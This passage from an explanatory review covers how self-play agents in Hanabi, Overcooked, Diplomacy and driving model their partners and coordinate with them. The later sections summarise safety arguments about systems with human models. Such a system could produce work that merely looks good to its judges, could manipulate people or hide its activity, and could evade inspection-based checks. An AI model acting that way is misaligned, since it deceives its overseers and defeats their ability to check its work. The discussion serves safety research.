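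Suppose an agent correctly predicts the human move with certainty in 60% of positions and gives it a probability of one in a trillion in the rest. Its loss is about 11.1, even though its first choice is right more often than a random guess would be. Reinforcement learning tends to make agents this certain, because an agent gets the most reward by always choosing the move it values highest. In the three-player game, the best response trained on the released games has a loss of 29.89, compared with 8.60 for self-play, yet its score with the proxies is nearly double that of self-play. The difference between 12.60 and 10.82 in the two-player game is therefore very weak evidence of what either agent has learned.

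A low loss is more informative, because a policy can't achieve one just by hedging across many moves. Off-belief learning's loss of 1.33 is equivalent to guessing evenly among about four moves, and a Hanabi player nearly always has many more options. Its policy therefore contains information about what people do, even though it learned without human games.

### Looking for the partner inside the agent

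Researchers can test what an agent represents by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact about the partner from the agent's internal activity. Training the probe does not change the agent. If the probe succeeds in games it was not trained on, the agent's network contained the information in a form that is easy to read.

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents together to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. They then used probes to predict which landmark each of the other agents would cover. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Probes of the first layer of an agent's network were right 50% to 70% of the time, more often than probes of the agent's raw observations. The network had evidently transformed the agent's observations in a way that made its partners' destinations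 clearer, though the cue may have been as simple as which landmark a partner was near.

The study also found agents that failed with unfamiliar partners. In one training run, an agent covered landmark 3 in 99% of the successful games. The researchers then paired it with two programs that always went to fixed landmarks. The team covered all three landmarks in 78% of games when the programs left landmark 3 free, but in only 5% when they left landmark 1 free and 2% when they left landmark 2 free.

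The evidence that agents can model their partners and the evidence that they fail with new ones come from different agents. A probe could score well on agents with fixed favourites by always naming the favourite, so for their main probe results Matiisen and colleagues used agents trained with a random order in every game, which prevented such fixed roles. Those agents did about as well with the fixed programs as with each other. The study shows that agents can come to represent their partners without human data, but not that agents with such representations fail with strangers.

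In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) studied when these representations appear. They paired an agent with Overcooked partners that differed in how fast they could fill pots and serve soup. The agent could not see these speeds directly, but it had a memory and an extra action that told the partner which of the two jobs to do, so it could score more by working out which job suited the partner. It was rewarded only for making soup.

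The researchers tested agents with 46 different partners in five kitchens. At the start of a game, the probes predicted the partner's speeds no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent watched the partner work. They did best on agents that had trained with varied partners, and less well on agents that had trained with only one. They did worst on agents that had trained with the same variety of partners but could not tell them what to do, because those agents had less use for information about a partner's speeds.

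The agents also acted on what they had learned, tending to give partners the job that suited them. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through with one that had the opposite strengths, the agents changed the partner's job and soup production recovered. In a separate experiment, agents that could not see their partners still delivered 9.43 soups per game with new partners, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without a memory.

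These results help explain why ordinary self-play may teach an agent so little about its partners. In self-play, the partner is a copy of the agent with the same abilities and habits in every game, so the agent gains nothing by checking them. But Mon-Williams and colleagues studied only a simple property, speed, in partners that always obeyed instructions, so their agents may have no representation of what a partner believes or intends.

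Designers can also build a model of the partner into an agent. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a network that estimates how likely an Overcooked partner is to have each of several intentions, such as picking up an onion. The game provides the correct answers for training, so the network needs no recordings of people. However, a person has to write the list of intentions.

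An agent may have information about the other player and still not use it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used probes to look for hidden facts, such as opponents' strategies and private cards, in the internal activity of language models, and describes a gap between these internal beliefs and the models' actions. Such a gap could cause a system to fail to coordinate even if it had a good model of the other player.

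### Conventions, human models and models of other agents

An agent that fails with human partners may lack human conventions, lack a model of humans, or be unable to model other agents at all. These explanations are distinct, since conventions and models of people can exist separately. A visitor from abroad may know a great deal about people without knowing which side of the road they drive on. A robot built always to swerve right will pass safely among people who do the same, even though it doesn't predict what anyone will do.

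The evidence best supports the claim that self-play agents lack human conventions. The strongest evidence comes from Hanabi, where agents attach private meanings to hints, and driving provides similar evidence. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that pure self-play can produce "effective but alien driving conventions". *SPACeR* (2025) likewise lists divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads, even though large-scale self-play produces robust drivers.

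An agent can know something about its partner and still fail completely to coordinate, because it may lack only a few bits of information. Choosing between driving on the left and on the right takes one bit. Identifying one of the 120 codes that match colours to card positions in Hanabi takes $\log_2 120\approx6.9$ bits, though real Hanabi conventions are much richer than these codes. Identifying one of the 6,840 codes in Lerer and Peysakhovich's landmark game takes about 12.7 bits.

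Missing conventions don't explain every failure either. The Overcooked agents that got stuck because of a few stray plates could not handle an unfamiliar kitchen, and a better human model might not have helped.

The claim that these agents lack a human model is partly true, but the evidence for it is how they were trained, not their failure to coordinate with people. An agent that has never met a person or seen human data can't have learned anything peculiar to people. It can still predict some of what people do, because people respond to the same rules and rewards. DORA does this weakly, and agents trained with off-belief learning do it fairly well. On a broad definition, both have a partial human model.

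Failure alone is poor evidence that an agent lacks a human model, because systems that certainly have one fail too. The Hanabi clone is itself a human model, and the Overcooked planner used a clone to predict its partner, yet both did badly. A model also doesn't have to be accurate to help. Carroll and colleagues found that their clone predicted real people much less well than it predicted the proxy, but practising with it still made an agent a better partner for people.

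The evidence shows that agents trained without human data can model other agents, at least to some extent. The probe studies found information about partners in such agents, and so did Zhang and colleagues when they tested an agent trained with a varied pool. DORA computes a strategy for every other player before it moves, although it models them as copies of itself.

### Building AI without human models

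In *Thoughts on Human Models*, the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) call for more work on safe artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities at or above human level) that does not rely on models of humans. They are mainly concerned with models of what people value or approve of, but also with systems that imitate other aspects of human thought or behaviour. Their concern does not cover every ability to predict human moves, so DORA's partial success at predicting orders would probably not worry them.

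Their main argument is that an AI's work is harder to check when the AI has a model of humans. Suppose people ask a system to design a city's transport network and then judge the result. If the system has learned what people approve of, it may produce a design that looks good but isn't. If it knows only about transport, a design that looks good is better evidence of quality.

Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and every good design looks good to the judges. If 10% of the bad designs also look good, a design that looks good has a 91% chance of being good. If the system has learned to please the judges, and 80% of its bad designs look good, that chance falls to 56%. Avoiding human models does not remove this problem entirely, because designers who keep rejecting systems with visible flaws will also tend, more slowly, to select systems whose flaws they can't see.

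Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that a system's errors are more dangerous when it contains detailed information about people. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of a goal, a system meant to satisfy human values could pursue what people most want to avoid, whereas a puzzle solver would only try to do badly at puzzles. A good model of human psychology would make it easier for a system to manipulate people or hide its activity from them. A system that pursues human values could also become a target for threats against those values.

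Two further concerns are more speculative. A very detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and a system that models people might develop parts that pursue goals of their own. The added risk from the second is thought to be small.

A related proposal, STEM AI, would train a system only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would inspect the system's internal workings to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. One advantage is that a complete ban on reasoning about people may be easier to enforce than a partial one. An inspector might be able to tell whether a system is reasoning about people at all, but not whether it is reasoning about how to help them or how to deceive them.

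Current probes fall well short of what this would require. They test for one chosen fact, such as a partner's speed, in a small network. If a probe finds nothing, the information may still be there in a form the probe can't detect. A system restricted to technical problems might also build another system that reasons about people.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge several difficulties. A system that does not model people may not be very useful, because people would have to specify what they wanted as an exact task, without referring to human preferences. Even an apparently neutral task can reveal something about people, since a transport network has to suit its passengers and puzzles reflect their designers. Modelling people may also be the best way to perform well at many tasks.

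Another objection to leaving people out is that a system with no knowledge of them could do little to help make other AI serve human values, yet it could speed up the technology that makes this urgent. Human oversight is also a difficulty, because if people give a system feedback on its reasoning as well as its answers, the feedback carries information about them.

Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Self-play in Overcooked or Hanabi is a small version of such training, and it leaves out much of what people share. The drawback is that people often can't work with the trained agents.

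A system that coordinates poorly with people may still be dangerous. DORA beat top players at two-player Diplomacy without any human data, because a strong enough strategy in such a contest does not need to predict the opponent. Leaving out human models may reduce the danger of manipulation, since a system without human language could not persuade anyone with words, but it gives no protection against a system that can win by other means.

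A system trained without human data can still learn to work with people and predict them. Agents trained with off-belief learning do both fairly well in two-player Hanabi, at least with people who resemble the recorded players. An agent trained with varied partners can also learn to watch a partner and adjust, even when that partner is a person it has never met. It then forms its model of the person after training, when its designers may no longer be checking for one.

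A self-play agent may also need only a little human data to learn much of what it lacks about people. In the driving experiments, 20 observations were enough to teach an agent which side of the road to use, and half an hour of recordings greatly reduced at-fault collisions. This helps anyone who wants to repair such an agent, but it also means that a small leak of human data could undo much of the protection if the agent's ignorance of people is meant as a safeguard.
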